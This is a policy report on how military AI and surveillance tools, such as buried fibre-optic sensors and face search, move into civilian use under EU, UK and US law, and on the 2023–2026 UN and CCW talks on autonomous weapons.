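Jungherr and colleagues surveyed each person only once, a month before the Iran war, and did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia or Israel. None of these experiments tested how the public responds when companies call a product combat-proven. Researchers could tell one group that a drone had hit most of its targets in Ukraine, another that crews had abandoned it, and a third nothing about its record, then compare how many in each group wanted their own army to buy it.

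## War-tested tools at home and the civil law they meet

When Britain gained access to Ukraine's battlefield recordings in August 2026, the first system due to enter service was for use in Britain. The UK government announced that a sensor using "Ukrainian data and UK technology" would soon guard a defence site "from protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". It said the technology could later be used at airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. It did not name the site, according to Lunden (2026), in *UK gets its hands on Ukraine’s Avengers AI data*.

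The sensor is a buried fibre-optic cable. It presumably comes from Sintela, a Bristol company that specialises in fibre-optic sensing and is one of the three start-ups with pilot projects.

### How a buried cable detects footsteps

Moskvitch's *When light listens to your every step* describes the method, called distributed acoustic sensing, which turns ordinary telephone and internet cable into a long row of buried microphones. A laser at one end sends short pulses of light down the cable. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of each pulse back to the start. When somebody walks overhead, the ground presses on the cable and stretches it very slightly, which changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where the person is. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an echo from five kilometres away arrives after

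10 km / 200,000 km per second = 50 microseconds.

The cable picks up lorries, deer and rain as well as intruders, and software has to tell them apart. Sintela trained its software on more than a million hours of real-world data, according to the Association of Pacific Ports' *About Sintela*. The company promises "100% positive detections with zero nuisance alarms" in its listing for the International Security Expo, which is hard to believe. *Advancing Perimeter Security*, a university study, used deep learning to sort vibrations into events such as passing vehicles and tampering with a fence, and its best method was right about 86 per cent of the time. At that rate, a fence with 200 events a day would produce about 28 wrong labels. The study did not test Sintela's product, which may do better.

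It is unclear from the British announcement what the Ukrainian data adds. The Avengers dataset consists of pictures from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, and software cannot learn to recognise the vibration of footsteps from pictures. The pictures could help train cameras that check what set off an alarm, or Ukraine may have supplied other recordings.

Sintela's sensing technology was also in use well before the Ukrainian deal. The company delivered a system to US Customs and Border Protection in 2020 and won a support contract worth up to $35 million in 2025, according to CADSI's *Sintela Awarded $35 Million Contract for Border Security Services by U.S. Government* (2025). Homeland Security Today's *Elbit Integrates Sintela’s Detection Technology Into U.S. Border Control System* describes a system that listens for people on and under the ground along the Mexican border and uses machine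 learning to identify threats. It had guarded the border for years before anyone called it battlefield technology, whereas Coyne and Hall's boomerang argument would predict a tool that armies developed abroad and then brought home.

### Protesters and hostile actors

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, presented the partnership as a way to save lives in Ukraine and protect infrastructure at home. *Burnham to Use Ukrainian Military Tech to ‘Protect UK Bases From Protesters’* (Williamson, 2026), an article in the left-wing outlet Novara Media, instead linked the pilot to a 2025 break-in at the air base RAF Brize Norton, where members of Palestine Action sprayed two aircraft with red paint. The government then banned the group as a terrorist organisation. Vince Hooper warned in Independent Australia's *Ukraine's battlefield AI could put Australian protesters under surveillance* that the technology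 could reach Australia through AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States.

People who cut through the fence of an air base are trespassing whatever their cause, and a government is entitled to detect them. A buried cable is one of the less intrusive ways to do it, because it does not record faces or names. The critics have a better case against the phrase "protestors and hostile actors", which groups people who may be demonstrating lawfully with spies, and against the later sites, because a cable beside a railway would also detect people using a public footpath.

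The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* promises "proportionate governance" and safeguards for data, but it creates no legal obligations and sets no conditions for use outside defence. Whether anyone checks the system before a prison or station uses it therefore depends on ordinary civil law.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU has the most detailed civil rules on such tools. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and two of them concern face recognition.

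The EU AI Act bans the method Clearview AI used to build its database. Under Article 5(1)(e), nobody may sell or use AI that creates or expands a face recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means copying pictures of faces in bulk from the internet or security camera footage without looking for anyone in particular. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban has no exception for police. The Act still allows collecting pictures of one suspect. It also allows scraping without AI, although data protection law may forbid that.

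The ban covers building or expanding a database, but the Future of Privacy Forum doubts that it stops police from searching one completed before the ban took effect. It is also unsettled whether European police may search a database built outside the EU. However, EU law on police data allows biometric searches only where strictly necessary, and the forum thinks untargeted scraping fails that test.

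The other ban concerns live face recognition, in which cameras compare people with a watchlist as they walk past. Police may use it in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then they need a national law that permits it, an assessment of the effect on people's rights, and approval from a judge or an independent authority. They still may not use it, for example, to look for a shoplifter or to scan a festival crowd for possible criminals, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

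### The military exclusion and the way back in

Neither ban applies to an army. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission had already left purely military systems out of its first draft in April 2021, ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war did not create the military exclusion. Negotiators added national security later, and recital 24 bases that on the EU treaties, under which national security is each member state's own responsibility, not on the war.

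The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. The Act does not cover a private contractor gathering intelligence for a spy agency, but it does cover a soldier using the same software to help the police. Because of the word "exclusively", a military system comes under the Act as soon as somebody uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily (recital 24). Whoever puts it to the new use must make sure it complies. A product sold to both armies and police is covered from the start.

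Recital 24 of the AI Act covers systems supplied for both military and civilian purposes, although it does not use the term "dual use". Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, was therefore not quite right when he told Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that the Act does not explicitly address such dual-use systems. But a recital only guides how courts read a law, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

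Deciding what counts as national security is harder. The court has defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state, which includes preventing terrorism. Preventing threats to public security is police work, to which the Act applies. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that the two are hard to separate in practice. A government that wants to keep a tool outside the Act therefore has some room to label its use as national security.

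### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk AI in biometrics, policing and migration from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties include managing risks, documenting training data and having people oversee the system. The amendment also banned AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The amendment kept the scraping ban, the limits on live face recognition and the military exclusion.

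The delay lets police and border agencies use face search without those duties for sixteen more months. This loosening happened during the war in Ukraine, but White & Case attributes it to unfinished technical standards and the time businesses needed to prepare, neither of which is related to the war.

### One face search tool, three users

Suppose an EU country's army licenses a face search tool to identify enemy dead. The tool's maker sells only to armies and built its database by copying billions of pictures from the web. The AI Act does not apply, so it does not require anyone to check where the pictures came from or how often the tool identifies the wrong person. Regulators could still pursue the maker under data protection law, as they pursued Clearview, though they would struggle to collect fines from a company abroad.

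The army then lends the tool to the border police for three months, to check travellers' faces against the database. The loan ends the exclusion, so the police have to comply with the Act. If the tool is still adding scraped pictures, using it is illegal. If the army has lent a copy that it obtained before February 2025 and that no longer adds pictures, the scraping ban may not apply. The limits on live face recognition would not protect travellers either, because recital 19 says that border control areas are not publicly accessible places. That leaves data protection law as the main obstacle until December 2027.

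The border police could also argue that the checks are a matter of national security because they are looking for saboteurs. If a court agreed, none of the Act's rules would apply, but if it disagreed, the police would have been breaking the law for as long as the case took.

Finally, a city police force buys the tool. The force cannot plausibly call ordinary crime a matter of national security. The sale would be illegal if the maker still scraped faces, and the police would need both one of the listed grounds and a judge's approval to scan shoppers in real time. The Act classes searching for a face in old security video as high-risk rather than banned, so the maker will need to show that it has tested the tool and documented its data, but only from December 2027. The 2024 text of the Act also gave public authorities that were already using high-risk systems until August 2030 to comply.

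The Act does not require anybody to examine the tool's record in the war at any of these steps. A conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, would at least oblige the maker to measure accuracy, which nobody appears to have done for face search in Ukraine. But the check comes after the army has finished with the tool. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to pass procurement and certification standards. Both are probably right, but military certification is meant to establish that a tool serves the army, and a tool can do that while misidentifying many innocent travellers.

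Besliu found that no EU institution tracks what happens to military AI systems financed by the European Defence Fund after the projects end. The fund put €18 million into one project on AI for military settings where data is scarce. One participant, the German company Hensoldt, has built computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft, but it told Besliu that nobody had used them for civilian purposes.

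### Europe beyond the EU, and the United States

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty obliges states that ratify it to protect human rights when public authorities use AI. Article 3 excludes national defence, and lets states exclude national security as long as they respect international law. The defence exclusion follows the organisation's 1949 statute, which put defence outside its work long before the war in Ukraine.

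A face search tool lent to the border police would stop being a defence matter under the convention, much as it would under the AI Act. But the convention requires states to assess and reduce risks. It bans no AI system by name and leaves each state to decide whether any needs a ban, so a government that wrote a careful assessment could probably keep the tool.

Britain regulates police face recognition mainly through data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. These laws can constrain the police, but courts usually apply them after a system is already in use. Essex Police, for example, had scanned crowds with Corsight cameras for more than a year before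 pausing them.

Data protection law would do even less about the buried cable. The operator of a military base could invoke the defence exemption. A prison or railway operator could not, but vibrations in the soil don't identify anyone until a camera films the person who caused them. The cable could therefore move from the base to the railway without any check on whether it works or whom it disturbs. The EU's rules on biometrics would not cover it either, unless the software could recognise people by their walk.

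In the United States, the tests depend on who uses the tool. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but it excluded national security systems and let each agency's chief AI officer waive the tests. It did not cover city police. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition, while many other cities have no rule on it. Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law, but it exempts contractors working for state and local government.

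The Pentagon has also given surplus equipment to police forces since the 1990s, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to increase the supply. But hundreds of American law enforcement agencies were using Clearview's face search before Ukraine was, so the tool did not reach them through a war.

### A ban written during the war

The EU's scraping ban is strong evidence against the idea that using a tool in war softens later rules on it. The Commission's draft of April 2021, written before the war, did not contain the ban. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, fifteen months after Ukraine began using Clearview, while Ukrainian officials were praising the results. The member states accepted it that December.

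Lawmakers made no exceptions to the ban on scraping, even for police, though they wrote several for police into the rules on live face recognition. Ukraine's searches for abducted children would have been a sympathetic argument for a police exception. The outright ban was in line with what data protection authorities had been ruling about Clearview since before the invasion.

The ban was easier to pass because it did not take tools away from any European army. Legislators could admire what Ukraine was doing with Clearview and still forbid the company's method at home. Enforcement is unproven, since earlier EU fines on Clearview achieved little. But it was harder in 2026 than before the war for an EU police force to buy a database still growing by untargeted scraping.

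## International rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2023 to November 2026

EU lawmakers could ban untargeted face scraping because they decide by majority, so no single government could block them. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026, opposition from two members, Russia and the United States, kept about a hundred other states from opening negotiations on binding rules.

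### Where states make these rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, and the five so far include a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the convention's work on autonomous weapons to a mandate its parties agreed in 2013. Experts met informally three times from 2014 to 2016, before a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

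The UN General Assembly decides by majority. Its resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but it can open negotiations or adopt a finished treaty for states to join. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. But such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in The Hague in February 2023, and the ICRC took it as a sign of "appetite for political action". About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. A similar number, not including China, endorsed a longer "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries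 attending signed a list of principles. Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

The United States presented its own alternative at The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version in November 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, promising legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The final version dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

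The summits and the declaration cover military AI in general but create no legal duties. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven fall outside them. Even a strong Geneva treaty would therefore have done little about the software used in the most disputed strikes on Gaza and Iran.

### How states at war and near it voted

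Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and states have passed a new one each year since. The texts are mild, expressing concern, asking for further talks and urging the CCW to press ahead with its work. The roll calls are still useful because they record the same governments' positions each year.

| State | 2023 (78/241) | 2024 (79/62) | 2025 (80/57) |
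|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| United States | For or absent | For | Against |
| Poland | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent |
| All states: for, against, abstaining | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 |

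The 2024 column comes from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For the other years, Human Rights Watch (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) list only the states that opposed or abstained, so "for or absent" means that a state was in neither group. In 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed another resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour, which is close to the totals of earlier years but does not show how Ukraine or Poland voted.

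In 2024, six of the 15 abstentions came from Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, none of which had abstained the year before. This was probably not a coincidence. But Finland, Norway and Moldova, which also border Russia or Ukraine, voted in favour, so being close to the war did not determine how a government voted.

The content of the resolution may explain the abstentions better. In 2024 the Assembly ordered new consultations in New York, outside the CCW (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots regretted in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Once the mandate for a second forum was gone, Ukraine, Romania and the Baltic states stopped abstaining. They may have objected more to moving the talks or speeding them up than to rules themselves.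 Poland does not fit this explanation, since it abstained again. Ukraine's preference for a forum in which Russia has a veto would also be odd, unless Ukraine was in no hurry for a treaty.

The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president by then, which seems enough to explain the change, and the war with Iran had not yet begun. Argentina, which is far from any war but whose president is close to Trump, went from voting in favour to abstaining at the same time. Israel was fighting in Gaza when it abstained in 2023 and 2024, and it voted against the resolution only in 2025, when the United States did.

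Russia's delegate explained its 2023 vote by saying that the resolution sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia's conduct in the CCW makes this argument hard to take at face value, though it is reasonable to prefer one forum to two. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless states restricted observers, so the whole meeting took place informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

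Russia, Israel and the United States, the main opponents of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, also opposed a broader one on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. A third resolution that year demanded human control over nuclear command systems. The same three countries voted against it, as did Britain and France, which had not opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons.

### The expert group's text

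In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

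The largest gap in the drafts, the exclusion of drones with terminal guidance, is older than Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon and the ICRC's 2016 definition both left these drones out. Armies have since built them in huge numbers, but nobody had to rewrite the definition to allow them. The gap is therefore not an example of war changing rules by making weapons ordinary, which should have led the drafts to weaken human control where armies had fielded new systems.

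Small differences in wording could still change which weapons a rule covers. A November 2024 draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it without a person intervening. With "or", the text might cover a drone whose pilot merely accepts a target the software has marked. A text that required the software to both identify and select the target would not cover that drone.

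There is better evidence that states weakened the text at the end. In August 2026 the ICRC welcomed the draft report and judged that it reflected real areas of agreement (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The group's last session began on 31 August. Reuters reported doubts about the outcome because of American and Russian opposition (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*), but all 128 parties agreed on a report. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* adds that Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

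Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work towards such a treaty, called the adopted report "heavily watered-down". He and van Rooijen are partisan, but the ICRC approved of the August draft, which gives their complaint some support. Russia was by then apparently using the V2U, a drone that chooses its own targets, so it had a motive to resist firm wording on human control. But Russia had resisted binding rules long before it had the V2U, and Løvold does not connect any cut to the text with a particular weapon.

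### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, at which states can give the convention new tasks. The seventh opened with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia blocked the opening over the EU's right to speak. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes him as saying that the conference never formally adopted an agenda and that delegates worked informally all week.

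Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed them, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts almost hour by hour how the proposal then shrank.

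| Stage | What the draft had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or else "consider and formulate" a protocol or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
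| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change had a different effect. A protocol binds the states that ratify it, but an "instrument" could be a list of recommendations. Codifying existing law adds no new limits, so a government that already considers its weapons lawful would have nothing to change. The phrase "by consensus" keeps each state's veto at every later stage. States that "negotiate" accept that they are working towards an agreement, which is apparently why Russia rejected the word. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

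The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and cited its earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most other governments answered that the law of war was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

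Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that the glass was "half full or half empty", according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president had asked for a finished treaty by 2026.

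Thöni appears to have been right that the new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, but to have overstated how much further. Under the 2023 mandate, the group was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it is now to draft the instrument itself. Both mandates require consensus and leave the instrument's legal form open.

No published account of the conference reports Russia or the United States arguing that battlefield results had shown autonomous weapons to be safe or acceptable. The wars affected the talks more by creating resentment. Rauf said that many delegations saw the EU as hypocritical for speaking strongly about Ukraine while staying relatively quiet about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. The same resentment helped Russia spend the first day arguing over who could speak.

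### A deadlock older than the wars

The previous review conference ended in much the same way in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States, Japan and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules after eight years of work, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Governments agreed "merely to continue discussions", according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Biden was president then and Trump in 2026, so American opposition to a treaty does not depend on the party in power. The deadlock began before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so neither war can have caused it.

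Support for a treaty grew during the wars. Seventy states signed a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2022. By early 2024, Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 that considered a treaty necessary, and in November 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Both organisations want a treaty and may count generously, but the number of states willing to negotiate on the expert group's text also rose, from 42 to more than 70, and that count is based on governments' own statements.

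Current wars were one argument for moving quickly. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argued that a growing number of conflicts was speeding up the development and use of autonomous weapons, and asked states to open negotiations. The text under discussion had also matured, and campaigners had been pressing governments for years, so it is unclear how much of the new support came from the fighting.

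Supporting a treaty also demands little of a state that has no such weapons. In 2026 the states pushing for a treaty were mostly not at war, while Russia, Israel and the United States, which resisted one, were all using military AI in war. This division may disappear if autonomous weapons become cheap enough that every army faces them, as every major army had faced gas by 1918.

### The landmine ban

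No ban on autonomous weapons exists yet, so nobody can observe a war undoing one. The closest comparison is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which most states had joined and which had made the weapon disreputable even among some states that had not.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban was less established in Finland and Poland than it may appear, because they had joined only in 2012, among the last EU members to do so.

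None of the five was using mines in a war of its own. They had watched the war next door, where Russia, which never joined the treaty, laid enormous minefields that helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Their ministers argued that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon Russia would use against them, not that mines had become acceptable. This route differs from the one in which use makes a practice ordinary, and it is faster, taking about three years from the invasion to the first announcements.

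Ukraine was also a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch had reported that Ukrainian forces scattered anti-personnel mines around Izium in 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with more. Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025. Under the treaty, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is fighting an armed conflict. In July Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension. Ukraine is therefore probably still bound by a rule it has said it will not follow.

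The exit clause prevents a state that is already under attack from leaving but lets its frightened neighbours leave while they are still at peace, so it worked against those who hoped to keep the eastern members in.

About 160 states stayed in the treaty. In December 2025, when the planned withdrawals were already widely known, the General Assembly endorsed it by 159 votes to 1 (Russia), with 19 abstentions. A nearby war therefore led a handful of states to abandon the rule but did not discredit it elsewhere.

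Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons now have to choose whether to keep seeking consensus in the CCW or negotiate a treaty outside it. Landmine campaigners faced the same choice in the 1990s and went outside, as another group of states did for cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf expects the states most committed to binding rules to consider doing the same if the talks of 2027 and 2028 fail, and Løvold thinks they already have no other way. They could probably finish a strong text quickly, because the opponents would not take part. But Russia and the United States would not be bound by it, and governments along Russia's border have already left the landmine treaty for that reason. Lithuania also withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.
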